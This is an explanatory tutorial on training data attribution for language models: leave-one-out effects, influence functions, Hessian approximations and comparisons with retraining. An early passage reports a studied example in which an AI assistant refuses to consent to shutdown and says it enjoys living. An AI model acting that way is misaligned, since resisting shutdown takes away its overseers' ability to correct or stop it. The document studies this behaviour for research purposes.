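# Training data attribution for language models and the leave-one-out effect

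## The question, the terms and the leave-one-out effect

Training data attribution traces a model's outputs back to the examples the model learned from. A large language model given the words "The first President of the United States was" will very probably continue with "George Washington". Thousands of documents in its training data, from encyclopedia entries to quiz sheets, may have pushed it towards that continuation. Attribution methods try to establish which of them did, and by how much. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) ran this query on a model with 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. One passage their method identified as influential was about Washington's Thanksgiving proclamation of 1789.

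Another of their queries is harder to look up. A user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says that it enjoys living and learning. A model can produce that answer even if no document contains it. The reply might be a near-copy of one passage, a splice of several, or the result of something more general that the model learned from many texts, and we can't tell which from the output alone.

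Researchers usually make the question precise with a counterfactual, asking how much less likely the continuation would become if the model were retrained without a given document. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls this the gold-standard definition. Most methods in the field are attempts to estimate this change without retraining.

### Parameters, loss and training

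A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters and denoted together by θ. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts θ so that the tokens that come next in the training text get high probabilities.

The loss measures how badly the model does at this. For a sequence z made of tokens z₁ to z_T, Grosse and colleagues define it as

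$$L(z,\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1};\theta)$$

The less likely the model considered a token, the more that token adds to the summed loss, and a token it was nearly certain of adds almost nothing. For a query that consists of a prompt and a completion, only the tokens of the completion count. Suppose each word is one token, and the model gives "George" a probability of 0.8 after the prompt and "Washington" a probability of 0.99 after "George". The loss on the completion is then −ln 0.8 − ln 0.99, or about 0.23. Some methods average over tokens instead of summing. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods score a document by its mean token loss. The choice matters because under a sum, a long document can get a large score simply for being long.

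The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter were increased slightly. Each training step computes the gradient on the next small batch of examples and moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In ordinary training, an example affects the parameters only through its gradients, which is why many attribution methods compare the gradient of a training example with the gradient of the query.

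Language models usually go through more than one stage of training. Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data, typically trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set, often prompts with good responses, to turn the pretrained model into an assistant or a specialist. One form of fine-tuning saves memory and compute by freezing the pretrained parameters and training a low-rank adapter, which is a pair of thin matrices whose product the model adds to one of its large weight matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536.

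A question about which examples caused an output therefore has to specify the training stage. Removing a document from pretraining means redoing all the training that followed, while removing a fine-tuning example leaves the pretrained model unchanged. The shutdown reply in Grosse and colleagues' work came from a fine-tuned assistant, but they computed influence for pretrained models, so their scores don't measure what fine-tuning contributed to the reply.

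Researchers check attribution scores with rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists and ignores the sizes of the numbers in them. It is 1 if both lists put the items in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and near 0 if they are unrelated. A method could therefore reach a rank correlation of 1 even if it overstated every effect a thousandfold.

### Definition and sign

Write θ̂ for the parameters after training on all n examples, and θ̂₋z for the parameters after training on the same data without the example z. For a query q, the leave-one-out effect of z is

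$$\Delta(z,q) = L(q,\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(q,\hat\theta)$$

The training example z can be any unit one chooses to remove, such as a document, a passage or a prompt with its response. A positive effect means the example helped, because the loss on the query rises when it is removed. A negative effect means the model would have done better on this query without it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, call the two kinds of example helpful and harmful.

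In the presidential example, suppose that removing one document lowers the probability of "George" from 0.8 to 0.7 and doesn't change the probability of "Washington". The loss rises from 0.23 to 0.37, so the effect is about +0.13. For a language model, the difference between two losses is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so an effect of 0.13 means that the document made the completion about 1.14 times as probable as it would otherwise have been.

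An influence score is the number that an attribution method gives to a pair of training example and query. Its sign often causes confusion. Koh and Liang's formula gives the change in test loss when a training example gets slightly more weight, so a helpful example has a negative score. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) keeps that convention. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) flips the sign so that positive means helpful. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) does the same and notes the flip in a footnote. The difference is only in notation, but a reader who misses it will mistake the most harmful examples for the most helpful ones.

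Grosse and colleagues ask how adding a sequence to the training set, possibly a second copy of one already there, would affect the model, rather than how removing one would. The effects of adding and removing are equal and opposite for a very small change in an example's weight, but may not be for a whole example.

The loss is one choice of output. Others include the probability of a completion, the margin between the right answer and the alternatives, and the average loss over a test set. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates the behaviour to be explained from the units it is attributed to, which range from single tokens through groups of examples to whole domains of data. Individual training examples remain the standard unit.

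### Four numbers

We can compute all of this exactly for a model whose single parameter, θ, is the number it predicts every time. Its training data are the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss on a value y is half the squared error, ½(θ − y)². The total loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the training values, which is 4. If the query is the test value 2, the loss on it is ½(4 − 2)² = 2.

| Value removed | New prediction | New loss on 2 | Leave-one-out effect |
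|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 3.56 | +1.56 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 2.72 | +0.72 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The most helpful training value is 1, although the training set contains a 2 that matches the query exactly. The 10 makes the prediction too high, and the 1 lowers it more than the 2 does, so removing the 1 increases the loss more. The effect of an example depends on what else is in the training set. If the 10 is permanently deleted, the remaining values are 1, 2 and 3, their mean is 2, and the loss on the query is zero. Removing the 2 then leaves the mean unchanged, so the exact match has a leave-one-out effect of zero.

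The leave-one-out effect depends just as much on the query. If the test value is 8 instead of 2, the original model has a loss of 8. Removing the 10 raises that loss by 10, and removing the 1 lowers it by 3.5. The outlier is now the most helpful example in the set, so a training example can't be called harmful without specifying the query.

Adding a second copy of a training example and removing the only copy can change the loss by different amounts. With the same numbers, adding a second 1 would lower the mean to 3.4 and the loss on the test value 2 to 0.98, a decrease of 1.02. Removing the only 1 raises the loss by 2.5.

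### One retraining per example

Filling in the table took four retrainings, each of which was a division. With n training examples, it takes n retrainings, though each retrained model can be reused for any number of queries. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. Computing the leave-one-out effect of every document would take 3.2 billion more training runs. Grosse and colleagues estimate that even computing the gradient of every sequence in a pretraining corpus once takes about as much compute as pretraining did.

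Besides requiring a lot of compute, the leave-one-out effect is hard to measure because training is random. Two training runs of a neural network on identical data end with different parameters if the random initial parameters or the order of the examples differ. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the leave-one-out effect is very sensitive to this randomness. Removing one document among billions may well change the loss on a query by less than changing the random seed does. In that case, we would learn very little about the document's effect from a single retraining without it.

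A rival definition averages the effect of an example over every possible subset of the training data. This partly accounts for the dependence on what else is in the set, but it takes far more computation, because four examples have 16 subsets and each further example doubles the number. Researchers working on language models have mostly looked for estimates that start from a single trained model instead. The best known are influence functions, which use gradients and curvature at the trained parameters to predict the effect of removing an example.

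### Influence and textual support

People who ask where a model's answer came from often want a document that supports the answer, rather than the training data that led to it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) points out that two separate research communities use the word "attribution" for these different things. A corroborative source supports the output, while a contributive source is a training example that influenced the model to produce it. In the paper's running example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. A reference page with the same figure corroborates the answer even if it went online after training ended. A page is contributive only if it was in the training data and influenced the answer.

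A lawyer checking a model's draft of a legal document may need both kinds of attribution. Sources showing that the draft follows local law can come from anywhere, but finding out which earlier documents it borrows from requires tracing it to the training data. The two kinds can also be used together. Worledge and colleagues suggest that an output could be counted as memorised if a training text matches it exactly and was also highly influential in producing it.

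A page that states a fact may have no measurable effect on the model's output because many other pages state it too, while a passage that never mentions the fact may have a sizeable effect, for instance by teaching the model how sentences of that form continue. Koh and Liang found something similar with a simple image classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Many of the training images that made the model worse on a test image of a 7 were correctly labelled 7s. A person would group them with the test image, but the model treated them as very different from it, and training on them made it less confident that the test image was a 7.

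Text search measures resemblance. BM25, a standard search formula, scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model, so its ranking would be the same for a model trained on the whole corpus and one with random parameters. It therefore cannot measure influence in the leave-one-out sense. Researchers still use BM25 as a baseline because models often learn about a subject from text about it, so resemblance and influence may agree much of the time. In the four-number example, ranking the training values by how close they are to the query puts 2 first, ties 1 with 3 and puts 10 last. This ranking has a respectable rank correlation of 0.63 with the true effects, but it puts the wrong value first.

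OLMoTrace, built by Liu and colleagues, searches a model's full training set for the longest stretches of its response that occur there word for word. It keeps about one stretch for every twenty tokens of the response, choosing those whose tokens are jointly the least probable, which favours long and unusual wording. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, then ranks all the documents by BM25 against the prompt and response together. The search is fast because an index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. A response of about 450 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

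This is useful for checking facts. If the model writes a sentence about the Space Needle and the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open the training pages that contain the same words and judge whether they are reliable. Liu and colleagues use the heuristic that documents with overlapping text are likely to be influential, but they evaluated topical relevance. GPT-4o rated the top document for each response on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.82. They warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

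Exact matching has a weakness that is clear in program code, where renaming a variable or function splits the matching stretch in two. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on snippets with renamed variables and functions. With windows of 7 tokens, OLMoTrace still did better than a competing method, because such short windows seldom contain a renamed item. With windows of more than 15 tokens, it did much worse than that method, because the remaining fragments were common to many files and the true source no longer ranked first.

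A more demanding way to look for support is to train a ranker. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) do this in *DataDignity*, ranking candidate documents by how well they support a given response. Their title uses the phrase "training data attribution", but they describe influence methods as addressing a complementary causal question. To know the right answers in advance, they had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and things, and continued the pretraining of nine open models on these articles. They then asked the models questions about the articles, plainly and in disguised forms such as role-play or a prompt full of irrelevant filler.

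The test also includes what Li and colleagues call anti-documents, which keep an article's topic, names and much of its wording but delete or alter the facts that answer the questions. A method that only detects resemblance should mistake them for correct sources. The best of eleven text-retrieval baselines placed a correct source among its top ten documents for 37.3% of responses on average, and the trained ranker did so for 52.2%. The ranker's training data included anti-documents as examples of wrong answers, though the evaluation used articles that were not in that data.

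The large gain is in finding support. Li and colleagues know the true source of each fact because they planted it there, and their benchmark does not involve retraining a model without that article. The models also trained on paraphrases of the articles, and the scoring counts a paraphrase as a correct answer. Deleting one original article might therefore change a model's response very little, so the article's leave-one-out effect could be close to zero even though it is a correct source.

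### From regression diagnostics to deep learning

Statisticians were measuring the effect of one observation on a fitted model long before language models existed. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied the first derivative of an estimate with respect to the data, or how quickly the estimate changes when you add a little more weight to some value. For a mean, that rate is the difference between the value and the mean, so a single extreme measurement can shift the result without limit. Hampel used the derivative to compare the robustness of estimators, including trimmed means, which drop the largest and smallest values before averaging.

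Statisticians who fitted regression lines had the more practical worry that a single odd data point might be responsible for their conclusions. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) proposed a measure of how much each point contributes to a least-squares fit. It combines how far the point lies from the fitted line with how strongly the point can pull on the line. Such diagnostics measure what changes when a case is deleted, which is the leave-one-out effect for a regression. Cook (1986) granted that the influence curve had been valuable for designing robust estimators, but thought it might be "more of a hindrance than a help" for such diagnostics.

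Koh and Liang brought influence functions to deep learning in 2017. The method had a long history in statistics but very little use in machine learning, partly because it needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a model with many parameters, and partly because the theory assumes a loss with a single minimum. Koh and Liang showed how to approximate the calculation using only operations that take about as much computation as a gradient, and compared the estimates with the results of retraining a classifier for handwritten digits. Before Grosse and colleagues turned to language models in 2023, the largest models studied with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters.

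## Influence functions: estimating a removal without retraining

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example by calculating how fast the best parameters would shift if the example counted slightly less, and assuming that they keep shifting at that rate until it no longer counts.

### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

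$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta)$$

Suppose training finds θ̂, the parameters that minimise J(θ). Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) reduce the weight of one example z by a small amount ε in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* The parameters must now minimise J(θ) − εL(z, θ). Setting ε = 0 gives the original problem, and setting ε = 1/n removes the example.

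At a minimum the gradient is zero, since otherwise a small step would lower the loss further. If δ is the shift from θ̂ to the new minimum, then

$$\nabla J(\hat\theta+\delta) - \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta+\delta) = 0$$

For most models we can't solve this equation exactly, but we can approximate it when the shift is small. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ̂, and it describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The gradient of J was zero at θ̂, so after the shift it is about Hδ. The gradient of the loss on z changes a little too, but ε multiplies that change, and the product of two small quantities is small enough to drop. What remains is

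$$H\delta \approx \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \approx \varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Setting ε to 1/n gives the estimated shift from removing z entirely. By the chain rule, the loss on a query q changes by about its own gradient times this shift:

$$\Delta(z,q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Sindlinger and colleagues use the same formula for language models but leave out the 1/n, which doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every training example.

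### What each factor does

The training gradient measures how strongly a further training step on z would change the parameters at the end of training. An example that the model already predicts almost perfectly has a gradient near zero, and therefore a score near zero for every query. When Koh and Liang left out the part of the formula that reflects the training loss for their classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, many images whose full influence score was close to zero appeared highly influential.

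The query gradient shows which parameters matter for the query. Without the Hessian, the score would be the dot product of the two gradients, which is positive whenever a training step on z would also lower the loss on the query. This is a reasonable measure of relatedness, but it ignores the other training examples.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how the other training examples limit the effect of removing an example z. Suppose a model has two parameters, the curvature of the training loss is 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and the gradients for z and the query are both (1, 1). If the gradients are multiplied directly, each parameter contributes 1. With the inverse Hessian, the first contributes 0.01 and the second still contributes 1. Moving the first parameter raises the training loss steeply, so it barely changes when z is removed, while the second can move much further.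 Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points.

In the classifier of 1s and 7s from "Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions", the inverse Hessian changes which training examples count as harmful. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. Without the inverse Hessian, the formula therefore rates every training image of a 7 as helpful for a test image of a 7, and every 1 as harmful. Only with the inverse Hessian does it identify the correctly labelled 7s that made the model worse on the test image.

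In *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) examine what this discounting does in a language model. They split the gradient along the eigenvectors of the curvature matrix, which are perpendicular directions that each have a single curvature, called the eigenvalue. The inverse divides the gradient's component along each direction by that curvature. They first add damping, a small positive number on the diagonal of the matrix, to avoid dividing by zero. With a damping of 5, a direction with curvature 995 gets 200 times less weight than one with almost no curvature.

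They suggest that the high-curvature directions might correspond to general features such as sentence structure, and the others to more specific content. To test this, they took ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, and used a model with 1.3 billion parameters to measure how similar the sentences were. Unrelated sentences generally scored as more similar when the comparison used gradients alone than when it included the inverse curvature, so paraphrases stood out more clearly with the full formula. This result fits the suggestion, but twenty sentences are a small sample, and the experiment doesn't identify what any particular direction represents.

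Klochkov and Liu show that the influence function for a model that counts words but ignores their order is a version of TF-IDF, an older text-search formula that, like BM25, gives less weight to common words.

### The four numbers again

In the earlier example, the model predicts the mean of its training values 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4. Its loss on a value y is ½(θ − y)², so the gradient at θ = 4 is 4 − y. The second derivative is 1 for every value, so the Hessian is 1. For the test value 2, the query gradient is 2, and the influence score of a training value y is ¼ × 2 × (4 − y).

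| Value removed | Estimated shift in prediction | Actual shift | Influence score | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +1 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.67 | +1.0 | +1.56 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.5 | +0.72 |
| 10 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 | −2 |

The signs and the order from most helpful to most harmful are all correct, so the rank correlation is 1. But the sizes are wrong, and they make the 10 look like the most influential value when it should be the 1. The score for the 10 is also impossible, because it implies that removing the 10 would lower the loss on the query by 3, when that loss is 2 and a squared error can't be negative.

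One problem is that the formula underestimates the size of the shift. Removing the 10 moves the prediction by −2, but the formula gives −1.5. The difference comes from the term that the derivation dropped. Each of the four values supplies a quarter of the curvature, so removing one leaves only three quarters of it, while the formula still uses the full Hessian.

The formula also treats the query loss as a straight line. At a prediction of 4, the loss on the test value 2 has a slope of 2, so a straight line gives a change of −4 even with the correct shift of −2. The real loss curve flattens as the prediction approaches 2, so the loss falls by only 2. For this squared error, the straight line always leaves out half the square of the shift, which is 2 when the 10 is removed and 0.5 when the 1 is removed.

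For the 10, the two errors partly cancel, so correcting only the shift would make the score worse, moving it from −3 to −4. With a test value of 8, the errors add up, and removing the 10 raises the loss by 10 while the influence score is only +6.

### Leverage and larger removals

In this example, the estimated shifts are too small, but they are easy to correct. Removing one value leaves ¾ of the original curvature, so we divide each estimated shift by ¾. This changes −1.5 to −2 and +0.75 to +1, and makes all four estimates exact.

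The missing quarter is the example's leverage, written h. In linear regression, a data point's leverage is how much the fitted value at that point rises when its observed value rises by one. Here h is ¼, because raising one of four numbers by 1 raises their mean by ¼. Dividing the estimated shift by 1 − h is equivalent to taking a Newton step, which means recomputing the Hessian without the example and then jumping to the minimum that the new curvature implies. If the training loss is quadratic, as it is here, one Newton step gives the exact answer.

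In logistic regression, the curvature of the loss changes with the parameters, so a Newton step is only approximate, but the correction keeps the same form. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives it for the effect of removing an example on that example's own loss, and finds that the Newton estimate is exactly the influence estimate divided by 1 − h. At a leverage h of 0.01, the correction increases the estimate by about 1%. At 0.5 it doubles the estimate, and at 0.9 it multiplies it by ten.

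The leverage correction matters more when there are fewer examples per parameter. For ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, *TICDA* (2026) notes that the average leverage is below d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples. The correction is therefore negligible when n is much larger than d. When n is smaller than d, leverages approach 1 and the uncorrected score becomes inaccurate.

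*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) applies the correction to the removal of groups by dividing each example's estimated shift by its own 1 − h and adding the results. If we remove both the 1 and the 10 from the four numbers, the mean of the remaining 2 and 3 is 2.5, so the true shift is −1.5. The plain estimates add up to −0.75 and the rescaled ones to −1. The rescaled sum still falls short because each correction accounts for losing only one value's curvature, although two values were removed. A full Newton step for the pair would be exact, but it requires a new inverse for every group tested.

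They tested the method on logistic regression models that classified images, sounds and emails from fixed features, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training set and refitting. The rescaled estimates were mostly close to the real changes, while plain influence functions usually underestimated them. Underestimation doesn't change the ranking if every example has about the same leverage, but in a task of telling cats from dogs, plain influence functions put the groups in the wrong order. The gap between the two methods closed when there were far more training examples than parameters, or when strong regularisation made the curvature less dependent on any single example.

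*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), also by Rubinstein and Hopkins, adds a second correction for group size, multiplying the summed shift by n/(n − k), where k is the number of examples removed. For our pair this factor is 2, which changes the summed shift from −1 to −2 and overshoots. For a mean, the result is too large by a factor of n/(n − 1), which would be negligible with thousands of examples. On film reviews, adding the second correction made the estimates much more accurate for large random removals.

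### Avoiding the matrix

The Hessian of a model with p parameters has p² entries. A classifier with 7,840 parameters has a Hessian with about 61 million entries, which a laptop can store. A model with 7 billion parameters has one with 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. The number of operations needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of p.

The order of multiplication saves a great deal of this work. The formula has the query gradient on one side of the inverse Hessian and the training gradient on the other, so we can apply the inverse to the query first:

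$$s = H^{-1}\nabla L(q,\hat\theta), \qquad \Delta(z,q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, s^{\top}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The vector s is the same for every training example, so scoring a million examples against one query takes one calculation with the inverse, then a million gradients and dot products. Grosse and colleagues count this as one of the main computational advantages over retraining. If there are few training examples and many queries, applying the inverse to the training gradients takes less computation. Klochkov and Liu did this when they compared 25 training images with 500 test images.

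We can also find s without writing down H. Iterative methods can solve Hs = v, where v is the query gradient, using only products of H with a vector. Such a product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction of the vector. We could approximate it from the difference between the gradients at two nearby points, but Koh and Liang use an exact algorithm from 1994 that takes about as long as computing a gradient.

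One of their two solvers is conjugate gradients, which turns the equation into a minimisation problem. The function ½tᵀHt − vᵀt has the gradient Ht − v, so its minimum is at t = H⁻¹v. Each step towards that minimum follows a direction that doesn't undo the progress made along earlier ones. The method needs at most p steps and usually gets close much sooner. However, each step uses the Hessian of the whole training set, so it requires a pass through all the data.

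The other solver is LiSSA, the Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, which uses a small random batch at each step. It starts from r₀ = v and repeats

$$r_j = v + (I - \alpha \tilde H)\,r_{j-1}$$

Here H̃ is the Hessian on the batch, I is the identity matrix and α is a step size. After enough steps, αr is close to H⁻¹v. With one parameter, a curvature of 0.5, v = 1 and α = 1, the recursion gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, approaching 1/0.5 = 2. With a curvature of 3, it gives 1, −1, 3, −5 and diverges, so α has to be small enough for the recursion to converge in the direction of highest curvature. Convergence is slow in directions of low curvature. At a curvature of 0.001, even with α = 1, the recursion takes about 3,000 steps to come within 5% of the answer.

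*Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) proves that LiSSA takes the same steps on a quadratic function as stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Klochkov and Liu use this equivalence to choose LiSSA's settings in advance instead of by trial and error. They estimate the largest eigenvalue and the sum of all the eigenvalues, which determine the step size and the smallest safe batch. For Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters, they recommend a step size of 0.0002, batches of at least 200 tokens and 2,000 steps, assuming a damping of 5. A single sequence usually fills such a batch, but each of the 2,000 steps takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and every query requires all of them.

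### Checks against retraining

Koh and Liang compared the estimates with real retraining on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images and picked a test image that it misclassified. They then retrained the model without each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence in either direction, removing one image at a time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. LiSSA, repeated ten times with 5,000 steps each, was also accurate. Each step used one randomly chosen image, so the calculation used fewer images than the training set contained.

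Logistic regression with regularisation is the ideal case for influence functions because its training loss has a single minimum. A harder test used a small convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, with 2,616 parameters and trained on a tenth of the data. After 500,000 steps the network still hadn't converged, and its Hessian had negative curvature in some directions, so a damping of 0.01 was added. Across the 100 most influential training images, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so it can be high even if every estimate is too small by the same factor.

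That result is encouraging, but it comes from favourable conditions. The network is tiny, and the test covers only the images with the largest estimated effects, which are the easiest to distinguish from noise. Koh and Liang also retrained from the existing parameters instead of from a random start. This suits an estimate based on a small change to those parameters, but it tells us less about what a new training run would produce.

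*LoRIF* (2026) includes a more demanding test on text, which takes 2,550 training runs to measure 50 leave-one-out effects per query. The training set is 1,024 passages from Wikipedia, 50 of which were chosen at random before any scores were computed. For each of 50 random seeds, the test compares a model trained on all the passages with 50 models that are each trained without one of the 50 chosen passages. It then averages the results over the seeds.

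Koh and Liang also found that the formula failed for a support vector machine, a classifier that uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − s), where s measures how confidently the model is right. The hinge loss is zero above s = 1 and a sloping straight line below it, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it doesn't exist. The Hessian then contains only the curvature of the regularisation term. The formula therefore ignores how the other training examples limit the change in the parameters, and its estimates were far too large.

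The fix was to replace the hinge loss's corner with a narrow smooth bend, but only for the influence calculation. The model kept the parameters it had learned with the original loss. The estimated effects then had a correlation of 0.95 with the effects measured by retraining, and the correlation was still 0.91 when the bend was a hundred times wider.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation gives each example its own weight, so the training loss must be a sum with one term per example. The ordinary next-token loss has this form, but Deng, Tang and Ma (2024) point out in *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* that some other losses don't. A contrastive loss, for instance, compares each item with several others, so removing one item changes many terms.

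The formula also assumes that training has a unique optimum. Suppose we write the prediction in the four-number model as the sum of two parameters, a and b. Any pair that adds up to 4 fits equally well, so the data don't determine which pair a new training run would find. The loss is flat along the line where a + b stays the same, so the Hessian has no inverse. Damping restores an inverse by adding artificial curvature in every direction, which also shrinks the estimated shifts.

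Training must also have reached that optimum, because the derivation sets the gradient of J to zero at θ̂. If training stops early, the gradient is not zero, and part of a Newton step would only continue the training. Koh and Liang show that close to a minimum this part is approximately the same whichever example is removed, so the formula can still isolate the example's contribution.

Finally, the curvature has to be positive in every direction. Where it is negative, θ̂ is at a local maximum of the loss along that direction instead of a minimum, and dividing by the curvature reverses the sign of that direction's contribution to the score. Large neural networks often violate these conditions. Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates agreed well with retraining for logistic regression but poorly for multilayer networks.

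## Why influence estimates and retraining disagree in neural networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with retraining on many neural networks. Before then, few people had checked this on any network besides Koh and Liang's small convolutional one. They varied the networks' depth and width, the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the method for inverting the Hessian, and the test example. For each setting, they measured the correlation between the estimated and actual changes in loss.

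### The fragility experiments

The first experiments used Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, because networks for it are small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, trained with weight decay, the rank correlation between influence estimates and retraining results was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse and needed damping of 0.001, and the correlation dropped to 0.508. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and greater depth also reduced it. The highest curvature of the loss grew with depth, which may be why a formula based on small shifts did worse. Replacing the exact inverse with an approximate one made only a small difference, so the solver wasn't the main problem.

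On MNIST, with weight decay and the test image that had the highest loss, the Pearson correlation between influence estimates and retraining results was 0.95 for a small convolutional network with about 2,600 parameters and 0.24 for the much deeper ResNet-50. The correlation also depended on the test image. For LeNet, which has 44,000 parameters, it was 0.83 for the image with the highest loss and 0.28 for an image with a median loss. Even for the smallest network, the estimates were good only for the training images with the highest scores. They were much worse for a sample around the 30th percentile, which Koh and Liang's test had left out.

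These results don't follow a simple rule. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, three of the five networks had a higher correlation without weight decay than with it when tested on the image with the highest loss.

The worst results came from ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs. For two test images, Basu and colleagues took the 50 training images with the largest influence and retrained a ResNet-50 without each of them, starting from the trained parameters. The correlations between the influence estimates and the retraining results were all below 0.15. But the researchers also doubted the retraining itself, because the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679 when they trained the original model for two more passes through the full data. That change could easily be much larger than the effect of removing one photograph.

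### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues agree that influence estimates match retraining poorly in neural networks, but they deny that this makes the estimates fragile. They go from retraining to the influence estimate in five steps, changing one thing at a time, and measure how much each step affects the result.

One reason influence estimates and retraining disagree is the starting point. Retraining from scratch is called a cold start, and continuing from the trained parameters is called a warm start. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. One training example pulls only a towards 1, and another pulls only b towards 1, so training ends with both at 1. If we remove the second example, nothing pulls on b, so it stays at 0 with a cold start and at 1 with a warm start. The influence function agrees with the warm start. It gives the second example a score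 of zero because the model already fits that example perfectly, which makes its gradient zero.

Damping produces the proximity gap by keeping the parameters close to their trained values. In the four-number model, which predicts the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, removing the 10 moves the prediction from 4 to 2. With a damping of 0.25, the prediction moves only to 2.5. Ending the retraining after a limited number of steps has a similar effect, so a damped estimate can also be seen as describing a short retraining.

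The non-convergence gap arises because training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Suppose training the same model stopped at a prediction of 5, instead of reaching 4 at the minimum. If we remove the 10 and continue to the new minimum, the prediction falls to 2, a shift of −3. But finishing the original training would have shifted the prediction by −1 even with the 10 still there. That part of the shift is irrelevant to what the 10 did, and in this case Bae and colleagues consider the influence estimate more informative than retraining.

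The remaining two sources are calculation errors. Linearization error comes from treating the response to removal as a straight line, which is why the formula in the four-number model gave a shift of −1.5 instead of −2. Solver error comes from stopping an iterative method such as LiSSA early. For example, the recursion that approached 2 through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 would give 1.75 if we stopped it there. Stopping LiSSA early has the same effect as adding more damping.

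### The proximal Bregman response function

Together, the first three changes define a new question, which Bae and colleagues express as an optimisation problem. Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped, converged or not, and let f(θ, xᵢ) be the model's outputs on training input xᵢ. For a language model, these are the scores it gives each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the parameters that minimise

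$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\,f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)\;-\;\varepsilon\,L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

The middle term is the removal. It rewards a higher loss on the example z, with ε = 1/n for removing it entirely. The last term is the spring, with damping λ. The first term replaces the training loss and keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to what they were. It uses the Bregman divergence

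$$D_i(y,y^s) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla \ell_i(y^s)^{\top}(y-y^s)$$

where ℓᵢ(y) is the loss on training example i when the model's outputs are y. The divergence is the height of the loss curve above its tangent at the old outputs yˢ. If the loss is convex in the outputs, the curve never dips below its tangent, so the divergence is zero at the old outputs and never negative. Squared error and the usual next-token loss are both convex in this sense, even though neither is convex in the parameters of a neural network.

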